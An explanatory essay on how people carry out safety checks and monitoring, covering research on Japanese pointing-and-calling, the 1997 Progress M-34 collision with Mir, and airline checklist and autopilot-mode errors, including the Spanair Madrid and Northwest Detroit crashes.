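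Haga tested how pointing affects gaze in 20 students, half of whom pointed at every shape they saw. A triangle or square appeared to the left or right for 0.75 seconds, a second shape followed in the middle, and the students clicked if the two matched. Nobody was allowed to speak. The students who pointed moved their gaze all the way to the first shape in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for the others, and kept it there longer (0.45 seconds versus 0.37).

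Their answers were no better, with 97% correct among those who pointed and 98% among those who didn't. Haga had expected this because he had made the task easy enough to do without looking closely. The last trial was also a hidden test. The triangle had a small gap at its tip, and Haga expected more of the pointing group to notice it. Three out of ten did, compared with two out of ten in the other group. A real benefit could easily have gone undetected in groups this small, but most of the students who pointed still missed the gap. Pointing evidently helps people look at the object, but Haga's experiment gives little reason to think it helps them recognise what is there.

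The evidence on whether pointing and calling prevents hasty responses is mixed. In 2007 Haga wrote that response times in the button experiment gave some support to the idea, but in his 2017 account he wrote that they did not differ significantly between the groups. That is odd, since one would expect people who point and speak before pressing a button to take longer. He did not explain in that account how the researchers timed the response.

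The evidence that pointing and calling helps memory is stronger, but still limited. In *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果*, Takahashi and Haga showed 16 students an instruction containing a machine's name, model number and four-digit setting for four seconds. After a distracting task of 1 or 30 seconds, the students had to pick out the machine from 16 candidates and type in the setting. Pointing at the instruction and reading it aloud reduced errors in the setting, which they had to recall, but not in the choice of machine, which they only had to recognise. A plant worker who reads an instruction and then walks across the room to carry it out would want help with both. Some of the students also suspected that the procedure had interfered with their memorising.

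The Railway Technical Research Institute has also studied how pointing and calling affects memory. In *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013) used five experiments to validate five functions of the method, including quicker eye movement and stronger memory.

Shinohara and his colleagues studied a different use of memory, choosing the right rule for the moment. Their 20 participants judged pairs of digits by one of three rules, and a cue before each pair showed which rule applied. When the rule kept changing, participants responded faster, but no more accurately, if they had pointed at the cue and called it out. The pointing came before the digits appeared, so the faster response does not mean that the whole procedure took less time. The result suggests that calling out a signal helps a driver prepare for what the signal requires, but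 it is not evidence that the driver will read the signal correctly.

The idea that hearing one's own voice provides useful feedback has the least evidence. In a driving-simulator study that IEEE EMBS describes, blood flow in the front of the brain increased most when people both pointed and called. The study had only five participants, and it measured brain activity rather than errors. Moving an arm and speaking would require some brain activity even if neither improved the check. To isolate the effect of hearing, an experimenter could have people make the same calls with and without loud noise in their headphones.

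### Seconds, haste and the empty gesture

In the simulator study, participants repeated the confirmation three times at each traffic signal, and the task took about ten seconds. If that time covers all three repetitions, each call takes a little over three seconds, during which a train at 90 km/h travels more than 80 metres.

Whether the extra seconds help depends on the time available. The invented check from the first section took a median of 40 seconds, and 21% of attempts overran a 60-second limit. Suppose that 5% of finished checks are wrong, and that pointing and calling cuts this to 0.8%, the same proportional reduction as in the button experiment, but adds ten seconds to the median. Overruns would rise to 36%, and total failures (overruns plus wrong checks) would rise from 25% to 36%. With a two-minute limit, total failures would fall from 6.3% to 4.8%. If the gesture added only three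 seconds, total failures at the 60-second limit would stay about the same.

Shinohara and colleagues describe the same problem in Japanese industry. Pointing and calling at a great many signals can overload operators, and the resulting fatigue and time pressure can cause errors. A manager who adds another call after every incident may therefore make the earlier calls less reliable.

In an undergraduate thesis at Osaka University, *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, Kajita (2017) tested what people do when hurried. In the first of two experiments, pointing and calling still reduced errors in a matching task under time pressure but did not improve memory. The task included some searching, which pointing may have made easier. In the second, Kajita changed the task and recorded separately whether participants pointed, called, and turned their faces properly towards the text.

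Participants without a time limit got faster as they went on but left nothing out. Under time pressure, participants kept pointing and calling to the end but paid little attention to the pointing. Later in the task, they sometimes skipped the careful look. Kajita suggests that they may have skipped it deliberately to save time.

In Kajita's experiment, the pointing and calling survived, but the check itself went missing. A supervisor can verify only the outstretched arm and the voice, although IEEE EMBS counts it as an advantage that a supervisor can easily verify that a worker has seen a signal. A driver who has met a green light at the same place every morning could point in the right direction and call "green" out of habit. Even a worker who does look depends on the indicator being right. At Three Mile Island, an operator could have pointed at the unlit lamp, called "relief valve closed"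 and been wrong.

### At work

On building sites, the usual failure is that workers don't point and call at all. For *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, Hamaguchi (2021) watched workers at a site in Osaka perform 70 tasks that required pointing and calling, and did not see it once. All the workers he surveyed there and in Fukushima knew the method, and about 70% had been trained in it. As reasons for skipping it, they cited embarrassment less often than being in a hurry, the job being short, or nobody around them doing it. The Japan Times guesses that foreign workers avoid the method because they feel silly.

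Hamaguchi then trained workers in the method and taught managers to praise those who used it and scold those who did not. About six weeks after the training, workers at the site where he also intervened himself pointed and called in about 90% of their checks. About two weeks after the experiment ended, when he watched from a nearby pavement, the rate was about 60%. The workers' questionnaire answers showed no significant change, and his presence may have caused some of the improvement.

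Hospital simulations show the same two weaknesses in other kinds of checks. Matsushita and Kobayashi, in *The Impact of Multiple Issues Related to Injection Practice Implementation*, observed 27 nurses preparing and giving injections. The nurses carried out only 20% to 70% of the necessary safety checks when they had no competing tasks, and fewer when they had several. In *User behavior during functional testing of the ventilator*, 28 participants in a simulated anaesthetic performed the recommended quick check of the breathing machine, but only one noticed that its tubes were wrongly connected. More gestures might have helped the nurses remember their checks, but it is much less clear that they would have helped the other 27 participants recognise the fault.

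In *An experimental study of signal vigilance errors in train driving*, Haga (1984) ranked failure to confirm a signal among the most dangerous human errors on Japanese National Railways. Nishiue recalls that soon after he began working alone as a conductor, he gave the departure signal one minute early because he had not called out the departure time. The driver noticed and kept the train where it was. Nishiue writes that on a single-track line, a mistake like that could have led to a collision. He takes the incident as proof of the value of calling out, but a second person prevented the early departure.

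The Institute has also developed training software that lets drivers and conductors experience each of the five functions. Shigemori, Sato and Masuda (2012) report in *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks* that trainees were more convinced of the method afterwards. That may make them less likely to skip it, but the study measured their opinions, not their errors.

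Results from everyday service are harder to find, and the best known comes from New York. Since 1996, subway conductors there have pointed, without calling out, at a black-and-white striped board on the platform before opening the doors. If the board is opposite the conductor's window, the whole train is alongside the platform. *Why Japan's Rail Workers Can't Stop Pointing at Things* cites a spokeswoman for the operator, who said that incidents of wrongly positioned trains fell by 57% within two years.

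The figure concerns train positions, not injuries or collisions, and it has no comparison group. The operator introduced the rule after a series of incidents in which doors opened in tunnels, and incidents often become less frequent after a bad run even if nothing changes. The rule also forbids conductors to open the doors if they cannot see the board, which could prevent many of the same errors even if conductors did not point.

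## Manual spacecraft docking: judging distance against fixed marks

Someone docking a spacecraft by hand has to judge its position and speed while it is moving, whereas a New York conductor looks at the striped board after the train has stopped. Computers handle most cargo spacecraft dockings, so crews mainly need this skill when the automatic system fails.

### Crosses and grids

A typical docking target is a cross mounted a short distance in front of a flat plate with a centre mark. From directly ahead, the cross covers the mark. From one side, the cross appears to shift against the plate. If the cross stands 30 cm in front of the plate, and the camera is 10 metres away and half a metre too far left, the cross appears about 1.5 cm to the right of the mark. If the ship is in the right place but pointing the wrong way, the whole target appears off-centre on the screen, but the cross still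 covers the mark. The pilot can therefore tell whether to correct the ship's position or its direction, provided the ship is close enough for the target to be clear.

Farther out, the pilot can estimate range by comparing the station's image with a grid on the screen. For small angles,

range ≈ true size ÷ angular size in radians

where one radian is about 57.3 degrees. Suppose a station is 30 metres across and each grid square covers one degree. An image 1.72 squares wide has an angular size of 0.03 radians, so the station is 1,000 metres away.

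Closing speed is harder to judge, because the pilot has to see how quickly the image grows. The growth rate is roughly the station's size times the closing speed, divided by the square of the range. For the same station and grid:

| Range | Width of image | Growth in 10 seconds at 5 m/s | Growth in 10 seconds at 6.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 0.57 squares | 0.01 squares | 0.01 squares |
| 1,000 m | 1.72 squares | 0.09 squares | 0.12 squares |
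| 500 m | 3.44 squares | 0.38 squares | 0.51 squares |
| 250 m | 6.88 squares | 1.72 squares | 2.42 squares |

At 1,000 metres, the visible difference between the two speeds is only 0.03 of a square after ten seconds. At 250 metres the difference is 0.7 of a square, which is easy to see, but the faster ship is then 38 seconds from the station.

Speed calculated from two range readings can also be unreliable. At 1,000 metres, misjudging the image by a twentieth of a square changes the estimated range by nearly 30 metres. If the pilot takes two readings ten seconds apart and makes that error in opposite directions, the calculated speed can be wrong by more than 5 m/s, so a ship closing at 5 m/s might seem to be standing still. Waiting a minute between readings reduces the error to less than 1 m/s, but the ship travels 300 metres in that time.

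The formula also requires the right value for the station's size. A station is an irregular cluster of modules and solar panels that looks wider from some directions than from others. If the pilot assumes a width of 30 metres but the side facing the camera is only 24 metres wide, the estimated range will be 25% too long.

### A test without radar

Uncrewed Progress cargo ships supplied Russia's Mir station and normally docked automatically, using a radar system called Kurs. A backup system, TORU, let a cosmonaut inside Mir steer the ship with two hand controllers while watching video from the ship's camera. Kurs equipment came from Ukraine, and each cargo flight used up a set. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia could no longer count on the supply or the price, so it had a reason to find out how much of a docking TORU could handle.

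*Collision in Space*, an analysis from a NASA laboratory that studies displays and spatial perception, describes the first attempt to use TORU from several kilometres away. Crews had previously taken manual control within 200 metres of the station. On 4 March 1997, Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliev, took control at 8 km but got no picture on his screen. He steered the ship clear using what he and his crewmates could see through the windows. Their guesses at how close it came to the station ranged from 30 to 200 metres.

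Controllers in Moscow suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the video signal, so they decided to switch it off for a second test. This also removed the readings of range and closing speed. According to the Stafford Task Force–Utkin Advisory Expert Council Joint Commission's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* (1999), a US-Russian review, the test was meant to find out whether a crew could dock without those readings. Under the normal flight rules, crews had to abandon a docking if Kurs failed more than 1 km from the station. In the second test, Tsibliev was to take over at about 6 km with Kurs already off.

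### The last six kilometres

On 25 June 1997, Progress M-34 was closing on Mir at an estimated 6.5 m/s, instead of the planned 5 m/s, when Tsibliev took control. He was supposed to keep the station centred on the screen, cancel any sideways drift, and brake when the station's image reached set sizes on the grid.

The image size marked a range, and the plan assumed the ship would reach that range at the right speed. With the same braking force, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a ship moving at 6.5 m/s needs 69% more distance to stop than one at 5 m/s. Even a pilot who read the grid perfectly and braked on schedule could therefore have braked too late.

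The camera showed Mir from above against moving clouds, and Tsibliev later said in NASA's *Collision and Recovery* that it was "difficult to make out the station". Michael Foale, the American on board, said the image grew too slowly for Tsibliev to see that the speed was too high. Tsibliev also had to turn the ship to keep Mir in view, and on the screen this turning looked much like sideways drift. The thrusters that turned the ship could also add forward speed.

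The other two crew members were supposed to check the ship's approach independently. According to Time's *A Bad Day in Space*, flight engineer Aleksandr Lazutkin would call out the ship's position from a window near Tsibliev, while Foale would measure its distance with a handheld laser from the module where it was due to dock. Neither check relied on Tsibliev's screen, so they could have caught an error in his reading of the image. But the ship was not visible from the windows when they needed to measure it. Lazutkin finally saw it rushing towards the station and told Foale to get into the escape ship. Nobody on the ground could help, because Mir was out of radio contact.

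According to *Collision in Space*, Tsibliev realised the ship was moving too fast when it was about 250 metres away, roughly a minute before impact. He braked continuously and tried to steer below the station, but the ship hit a solar array and the hull of the Spektr module at about 3 m/s, and air began to escape. The crew had about 28 minutes before they would have needed to abandon Mir, and they sealed off the module after about 11.

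These figures give a rough idea of when a warning would have been useful. Covering 250 metres in a minute means averaging about 4 m/s. If the ship braked steadily and hit at 3 m/s, it began the minute at a little over 5 m/s. At that rate of braking, it would have needed more than 350 metres to stop from that speed, and more than 500 metres from 6.5 m/s. In the table above, the difference between 5 and 6.5 m/s is only 0.13 of a square after ten seconds at 500 metres.

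Tsibliev would have needed less warning to miss the station than to stop short of it. In later simulations, several manoeuvres avoided the collision, and in some cases the ship would have missed if he had done nothing. So a minute's warning may have been enough to prevent the accident, but only if he already knew which escape manoeuvre to make.

Tsibliev was also tired. He had gotten two days of rest in four months and reported sleeping poorly in the two weeks before the collision. During those months the crew had dealt with a fire, coolant leaks, extreme heat and power failures. Their pay depended partly on completing planned tasks, which gave them a reason to carry on when something seemed wrong.

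Experiments make it plausible that tiredness affected the docking. Piechowski, Kalkoffen and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance in a manual spacecraft docking task*, found that a night without sleep reduced novices' accuracy only at the harder levels. *On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures* reports that docking was less successful after sleep loss combined with isolation, but not after isolation alone. The Joint Commission called fatigue and stress only possible contributing factors.

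Tsibliev was also out of practice. The Joint Commission dates the crew's last docking simulation to five and a half months before the collision. *Collision in Space* puts Tsibliev's at four months before, just before launch, but that figure cannot be exact because the crew launched on 10 February, about four and a half months before the collision. Mir had no simulator for him to practise on.

### Competing explanations

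Energia, the company that ran Mir, blamed the commander. *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR* (1997) presents its finding that Tsibliev broke procedure by braking late and failing to cancel the ship's sideways speed. Ryumin said that at 400 metres the ship was moving too fast both forwards and sideways, but Tsibliev chose to continue. A few days earlier, an official Russian inquiry had found Tsibliev and Lazutkin culpable "beyond any doubt", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beleaguered Mir Crewmen May Be Fined in Accident* (1997). Tsibliev had already told reporters that "a scapegoat can always be found."

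The ship's late braking and sideways drift do not show whether the commander could have seen the problem in time. The claim that he chose to continue at 400 metres matters more, because it implies he had already recognised the danger. *Collision in Space* says he recognised it at 250 metres, but also notes that his last thruster firings do not look like an attempt to abandon the docking.

Energia had approved the test, so it also had an interest in the answer, though Ryumin did admit mistakes on the ground. Controllers had agreed to leave the flight engineer out of the operation, and the commander's good simulation results had encouraged them to go ahead. But the Joint Commission found that the crew's ground training had not reproduced the moving Earth and clouds behind the station, so the simulations left out one of the main reasons the real image was hard to read.

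A second explanation concerns the ship's loading. The Los Angeles Times reported suspicions at Mission Control that Tsibliev had not allowed for more than a ton of rubbish on board. According to Discover magazine, however, the commander fired the braking thrusters for longer to compensate for their low pressure and the ship's extra weight. NASA's later analysis found the ship's centre of mass well within acceptable limits, which weakens the idea that badly placed rubbish made it hard to steer. Extra weight would still have made it harder to stop. The Joint Commission found that the braking engines had produced less thrust than normal but did not list overloading as a cause.

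Tsibliev's defenders blamed the test. Aviation Week's *Cosmonauts not to blame for Progress collision, Stafford says* reports that Thomas Stafford, the former astronaut who led the American half of the Joint Commission, attributed the collision to decisions on the ground rather than crew error. The Irish Times' *Overwork led to `Mir' problems, report says* reports that the head of another Russian commission named overwork and insufficient training as key factors and blamed neither the commander nor mission control.

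When cosmonauts later tried a similar approach in simulators, some missed the docking port and others hit the station. The one who braked successfully had partly ignored the instructions. These results are weaker evidence against the test's design than they seem, because many of the simulations gave the ship a badly displaced centre of mass, which probably made them harder than the real docking.

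The Joint Commission found no single root cause but listed several factors, including poor planning, an inadequate safety review, the missing data, the long gap in training, and too little fuel for a second attempt. The missing data seem particularly important, because a reading of closing speed would have shown the problem at 6 km, however tired the commander was or however cloudy the background, though he might still have continued the docking.

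### Dockings that worked

The US Space Shuttle docked with Mir nine times between 1995 and 1998 without a collision. Its crews flew the final approach by hand, but they had laser measurements of range and closing speed as well as a camera view of a docking target. They could use the target for alignment and the lasers for speed, and they approached far more slowly than Progress M-34 did.

A more recent docking used TORU itself. Zak reports in *Progress MS-33 to re-supply the ISS* that in March 2026 a Kurs antenna failed to unfold on a cargo ship bound for the International Space Station. The station's commander, Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, described docking it by hand in *Командир МКС рассказал, как прошла ручная стыковка корабля «Прогресс» со станцией*, published by the Russian news agency TASS (2026). The ship approached automatically and stopped 180 metres away, and mission control then gave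 him permission to take over. He said the ship handled almost as it had in the simulator.

Kud-Sverchkov began from a standstill at a known distance, so he did not have to work out an unknown speed from a small image. The station was also much easier to judge at that range. With the grid and 30-metre station from the earlier example, an approach from 180 metres at 1 m/s makes the image grow by 0.56 of a grid square in ten seconds, while an approach from 1,000 metres at 6.5 m/s makes it grow by only 0.12.

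A count of successful dockings does not give a human error probability, because it may leave out attempts that crews abandoned or that ended in a near miss. Russia's advisory council cited such a count, 26 manual dockings, as one reason for confidence before the first Shuttle docking in 1995.

### Watching an automatic approach

After the collision, the Joint Commission recommended that crews have laser measurements and a display of range and closing speed. It also called for the flight engineer to support the commander in every manual docking, and for experimental dockings to take place only in radio contact with the ground.

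Today's crews mostly supervise automated dockings. Rambler's *Космонавты миссии Crew-13 отработали ручную стыковку «Прогресса» с МКС* (2026) describes an examination at Russia's cosmonaut training centre that August. Two cosmonauts each practised taking over a cargo ship with TORU and docking it at different ports, in light and in shadow. Instructors introduced faults, which the cosmonauts had to recognise, announce and correct while reporting to the ground.

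During a normal approach, the crew watch the target on a screen and check the ship's range and speed against limits. This resembles check-reading a meter with limit marks, except that the safe speed falls as the ship gets closer. A traditional American rule limits closing speed to 0.1% of the range per second, or 1 m/s at 1,000 metres and 0.25 m/s at 250 metres. At 250 metres, Progress M-34 was moving at about twenty times the limit. The rule is very conservative. A ship that followed it exactly would take 38 minutes to go from 1,000 metres to 100, and *Collision in Space* cites research suggesting that trained operators can handle faster approaches.

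If the ship exceeds its limits, the crew or controllers can order it to hold, back away or fly clear, depending on its design. On Europe's ATV cargo ships, which visited the International Space Station between 2008 and 2014, the crew could command an abort by pressing a button. This means the crew don't have to devise an escape manoeuvre in the last minute, but they must still recognise the fault while the ship has room to escape. The ship also needs enough fuel to escape, and preferably enough to try again, so that the crew have less reason to continue a doubtful approach.

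## Airline cockpits: checklists and monitoring the autopilot

Airline pilots supervise automation on almost every flight, whereas space station crews watch an automatic docking only occasionally. The flying pilot controls the aircraft, by hand or through the autopilot. The monitoring pilot checks the flying pilot and the automation, usually while handling the radio. Captains and first officers commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next.

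### Two kinds of check

A checklist covers things that must be right at a particular moment. Before landing, the monitoring pilot reads out "landing gear". The flying pilot looks for three green lights, which show that the wheels are locked down, and answers "down, three green". The monitoring pilot then checks the lights too. For most routine checklists, the pilots have already set the switches in a practised order, which airlines call a flow, and they use the checklist to recheck the most important ones. The checklist is therefore a second check, but by the same two people who did the work.

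Pilots monitor the aircraft throughout the flight. They track its speed, altitude and route, as well as the autopilot's mode, which is the task it is carrying out, such as climbing or holding an altitude. A short label on the main flight display shows the mode. The label changes when a pilot selects a new mode, but also when the autopilot switches by itself, for example on reaching the selected altitude. Nobody reads out a prompt to check the label, so a pilot can forget to look at it.

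### Sixty ordinary flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports how often both kinds of check go wrong. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from written procedures, however small. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of 1 to 38.

| Deviation | Number | Corrected |
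|---|---|---|
| Using a checklist to set the switches instead of doing the flow first | 48 | 1 |
| Failing to start a checklist | 13 | 10 |
| Other checklist deviations | 133 | 17 |
| Making a required callout late or not at all | 211 | 12 |
| Omitting a required verification | 113 | 1 |
| Not monitoring the aircraft's state or position | 67 | 9 |
| Deviations in flying, navigating, setting up systems and communicating | 314 | 111 |
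| Total | 899 | 161 (18%) |

People corrected a deviation most often when it had a visible effect. They corrected 32 of 62 wrongly configured systems and 25 of 33 lapses in dealing with air traffic control, where a controller may also notice the mistake. Skipping a verification doesn't change the display, and the setting being checked is nearly always right, so a pilot who skips the check usually sees no sign of the omission.

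Monitoring pilots may have noticed some of the deviations they did not correct. Monitoring captains corrected 28% of the flying first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers corrected 12% of the captain's. First officers may have seen fewer deviations, or they may have needed stronger evidence before contradicting a superior. Dismukes and Berman could not separate the two explanations. They cite simulator research in which pilots who had stayed silent about an error most often said they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention. The next most common reason was that they had not noticed it.

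On the 31 flights that Dismukes and Berman examined more closely, 89% of deviations had no apparent consequence, and about 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed. More worryingly, on eight of the 60 flights, the crew landed even though the aircraft was still not properly set up at the height where the airline's rules required them to break off the approach. All eight crews corrected the problem before touchdown, one of them only 200 feet up.

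Whether 15 deviations is a lot depends on what counts as an opportunity for error. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses. Berman saw an average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight across all the airlines, which would be roughly 1.6% of those items. Dismukes and Berman put the rate well below 1%, because each item can go wrong in several ways and they count each way separately.

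Some checks failed much more often. A pilot should call "one thousand feet to go" as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, just before a chime sounds. Pilots missed the call or waited for the chime about a third of the time. Either lapse defeats the purpose of the call, which is to alert the crew even if someone has set the wrong altitude and the chime doesn't sound.

These counts come from a single observer, who judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads. He had the most notes to take when the crews were busiest, so he may have missed some deviations. The crews also knew he was watching and may have deviated less than usual.

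### Why pilots miss items

In 42 cases a pilot left out a checklist item, gave an incomplete or wrongly worded answer, or failed to announce that the list was complete. Interruptions explain some of the omissions. In a practised sequence, each step prompts the next, so a pilot interrupted by a radio call may resume one line too far down. Pilots also postpone items they cannot yet complete and later forget them. But in many cases Berman saw no outside interruption, so a quieter cockpit would not prevent every omission.

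Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found memory failures in about 6% of 1,299 sampled US aviation safety reports. One of the four types they identified was the absence of a cue. The 6% is a share of reports, not an error rate, and it leaves out lapses that no one noticed.

The evidence about time pressure is mixed. In a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) study of accidents it attributed to crew error, 55% of the flights were running late. Dismukes and Berman found no significant increase in deviations on late flights, but their sample included only 15. Lateness is also a poor measure of time pressure, because a crew that is on time has to rush if a controller brings it in too high and too fast, and a late crew may have nothing urgent to do for an hour of cruising.

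Pilots recited a checklist from memory in 17 cases. In another 43, they answered without looking, answered before looking, or said that an item was correct when it wasn't. Reciting a familiar list feels faster and more natural than reading it line by line, but a pilot who has set the same switch hundreds of times can mistake a memory of an earlier flight for a memory of this one.

A pilot can also look at a wrong setting and see the expected one. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who glances over an air panel with six switches and two rotary selectors. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the pilot looks at one selector and answers "Set". In 2005 a Helios Airways crew left Cyprus with the pressurisation system in manual instead of automatic. They had missed the setting in their preparations and again on two checklists. The pilots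 passed out as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people aboard died.

### Watching the autopilot's mode

Expectation is also a problem in monitoring, because pilots usually think they know which mode they have selected. In a 2007 study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots as they flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The scenario included several difficult situations involving the automation.

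The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than they watched the mode labels. They often failed to verify a mode they had just selected, and they often missed mode changes that the autopilot made by itself. Watching the altitude will eventually reveal many mode errors, but the delay matters because an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute rises more than 300 feet in ten seconds.

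In other cases the pilots looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's path. Sarter and her colleagues attributed the failures partly to displays that obscured the automation's behaviour and partly to gaps in pilots' understanding of complicated modes. Training pilots to look more often would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Eye tracking alone cannot show what a pilot knows. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 2007 study as evidence that pilots can look at an indication without being aware of it, and adds that they may also know something without having looked. It recommends combining eye-tracking data with other evidence, such as the pilot's own account or use of the controls.

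Most studies have focused on the flying pilot and few have covered the monitoring pilot, so Jarvis (2017) collected eye movements from 17 Boeing 737 crews for *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*.

More recent work tries to infer from gaze what each pilot is doing. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* reports that a computer model could tell the flying pilot from the monitoring pilot with 97% accuracy. The most useful clues were how often and how long each pilot looked at a tracking task. An automated assistant might one day use such data to take over radio calls when the flying pilot is overloaded. But the 97% figure covers only recognising a pilot's role, which is much easier than recognising whether that pilot has noticed a wrong mode.

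### Four missed chances at Madrid

On 20 August 2008 a Spanair MD-82 crashed just after take-off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people aboard. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on the rear and front edges of the wings that let an aircraft fly at take-off speed. *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, the report Spain's accident investigators (CIAIAC) approved in 2011, reconstructs the missed checks from the flight recorders.

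The flight to Gran Canaria was due to leave at 13:00. The crew taxied out with the flaps correctly set to 11 degrees, but turned back because a temperature probe had reached 104°C. While technicians worked on it, the captain remarked on the long delay, and the first officer phoned someone to say they would have to change their plans. The technicians disconnected the probe's heater, and shortly after 14:08 the crew began the checklists again.

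At Spanair, the captain normally asked for flaps once ground staff had signalled that the area was clear, and the first officer then moved the lever. This time the captain did not ask, and the first officer did not move it. One colleague had described this captain as "the kind of pilot who asked for flaps", so the first officer may have been relying on a request that the captain almost always made.

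The crew then had three chances to catch the error. When they reached the flaps on the checklist after engine start, the captain told the first officer to request permission to taxi, and they skipped the item. The taxi checklist ended with a take-off briefing that should have covered the flaps, but the voice recorder picked up no reply from the captain. Just before take-off, the first officer ran through the final items and said "eleven", the correct flap setting, although the flaps were at zero.

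CIAIAC concluded that nobody had actually confirmed the flap setting on the instruments. The first officer may have recited the setting without looking, or he may have glanced at the indicator and seen what he expected. He could also have confused the current setting with the 11 degrees used on the first taxi about an hour earlier.

CIAIAC considered time pressure or a high workload "undoubtedly present". But the crew had time to look at the flap lever, which takes a second or two, because the second taxi lasted more than eight minutes. Any effect of the delay must therefore have come from their sense of urgency and from the other things on their minds. The first officer kept coming back to whether the autothrottle, which sets engine power, would work. A colleague travelling in the spare seat also talked with the pilots as they taxied.

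The four steps gave less protection than four independent checks would have, because the same two people carried out all of them and, after the first, probably believed that the flaps were set. If each step independently failed once in 100 flights, all four would fail together once in 100 million. With the 1983 nuclear handbook's formula for moderate dependence, each later step would fail about 15% of the time once the previous one had failed, and all four would fail about once in 29,000 flights. These figures are only an illustration.

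The aircraft was in the air for ten seconds. The stall warning sounded immediately, but the first officer suggested an engine failure, and the captain asked how to turn off the warning voice. The Madrid crew never realised what was wrong. Simulations suggested that the aircraft might have kept flying with its nose lower and its wings level. Moving the slats to their middle position would have reduced the stall speed from 160 to 130 knots. In 2005 a Boeing 737 crew leaving Washington recovered from a similar take-off because the first officer recognised the problem and moved the flap lever.

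### The alarm that stayed silent

The MD-82 has an alarm that should sound when the crew begins a take-off with the flaps in the wrong position. At Madrid it did not sound, and CIAIAC could not establish why. One possible cause was a fault in a relay that signals to several systems whether the aircraft is on the ground. If the relay wrongly signalled that the aircraft was flying, it could have turned on the probe's heater at the stand and disabled the take-off alarm. The hot probe may therefore have been the only visible sign that the alarm was not working, and disconnecting the heater removed that sign.

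A similar accident had happened in Detroit 21 years earlier. On 16 August 1987 Northwest Airlines flight 255, another MD-82, took off without flaps or slats and crashed, killing 156 people, including two on the ground. The NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988) found that the crew had not carried out the taxi checklist at all. Controllers had changed the runway, so the first officer had to listen to a new airport information broadcast and check that the aircraft was light enough for a shorter runway. The captain also missed a turning. Another pilot told the NTSB that this captain had a reputation as a strict, "by-the-book" pilot, so it is hard to blame the omission on a careless attitude.

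The alarm at Detroit had no electrical power. An official from Douglas, the manufacturer, testified that the crew would get no signal if the alarm's circuit breaker failed, although the company had wrongly said in an analysis that a light would come on (Lear and Hundley, *Families want answers at hearing*).

In 2007 another aircraft of the same family took off from Lanzarote without flaps. It rolled from side to side and lost height but did not crash. CIAIAC found that the crew had not tested the alarm before starting the engines, as their checklist required, and had left a circuit breaker open.

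Accidents like these make the alarm look less reliable than it is, because a crew that hears it can stop the take-off and avoid an accident. Dismukes and Berman mention many reports of crews doing so.

Crews also miss items that have no alarm. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) cites 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators blamed mainly on crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

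### Moving checks, slowing them down and automating them

Dismukes and Berman (2010) advise airlines to identify when pilots are juggling several tasks and likely to be interrupted, and to move checks to other times. During the study, one of the airlines they observed revised an approach checklist that pilots had to suspend until it was time to seat the flight attendants. Another procedure required crews to reconcile the aircraft's final weight figures just after leaving the gate, when they were also starting the engines and preparing to taxi.

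The case for moving such checks is convincing, but Dismukes and Berman do not give before-and-after counts of omissions. An early check can also go out of date. The Madrid crew had set the flaps correctly for their first taxi, and a check at that point could not have shown whether they would be set for the second.

For interruptions that an airline cannot avoid, Dismukes and Berman recommend that pilots pause before turning to the new task and note where and when to resume the old one, preferably with a visible reminder. For example, many pilots turn on the taxi light once they have clearance to land, so that they can check later whether they received it. Of the pilots Berman saw do this, only one habitually checked the switch at a fixed point in the approach, so the others could forget to look at it.

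Dismukes and Berman also want pilots to slow down, since a gaze of less than 0.3 seconds is too short to take in a setting properly. One first officer pointed at each overhead switch as he called it out, much as Japanese train drivers point at signals. An extra second for each of the 197 challenges and responses mentioned earlier would add just over three minutes to a flight, spread over ten checklists. That is a small delay, although some of it would fall at the busiest moments. Dismukes and Berman base their advice on research into attention and memory, and offer no trial that compares slower crews with faster ones.

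Electronic checklists reduce pilots' work. The most advanced ones sense the position of certain switches and show completed items in one colour and unfinished items in another, so an interrupted pilot can see where to resume. Only one of the 60 flights had an electronic checklist, so Berman could not compare error rates. Dismukes and Berman warn that pilots may become complacent, relying on the display and doing the preceding flow less carefully.

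The evidence is strongest for alarms, which have stopped real take-offs, but someone has to know when an alarm has failed. After Detroit, the NTSB recommended modifying the aircraft so that an existing fail light would come on when the alarm lost power. That might not have helped at Madrid, where the alarm may have had power but behaved as if the aircraft were already flying. Testing the alarm before every flight could reveal both faults, but the test is itself a human check, and the Lanzarote crew missed it.

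To make first officers less reluctant to speak up, some captains say before departure that they expect to make mistakes and that the first officer's job is to point them out. This might make first officers more willing to report errors without making them better at detecting them, so it would help only with errors they already notice.

### Fatigue

Neither accident gives much reason to suspect fatigue. Both Spanair pilots had 32.5 hours off before reporting for duty at 08:00 and crashed less than six and a half hours later. The NTSB found nothing unusual in the Northwest pilots' activities over the previous two or three days. Time off does not guarantee sleep, but crews who appear rested can still miss an item they have checked thousands of times.

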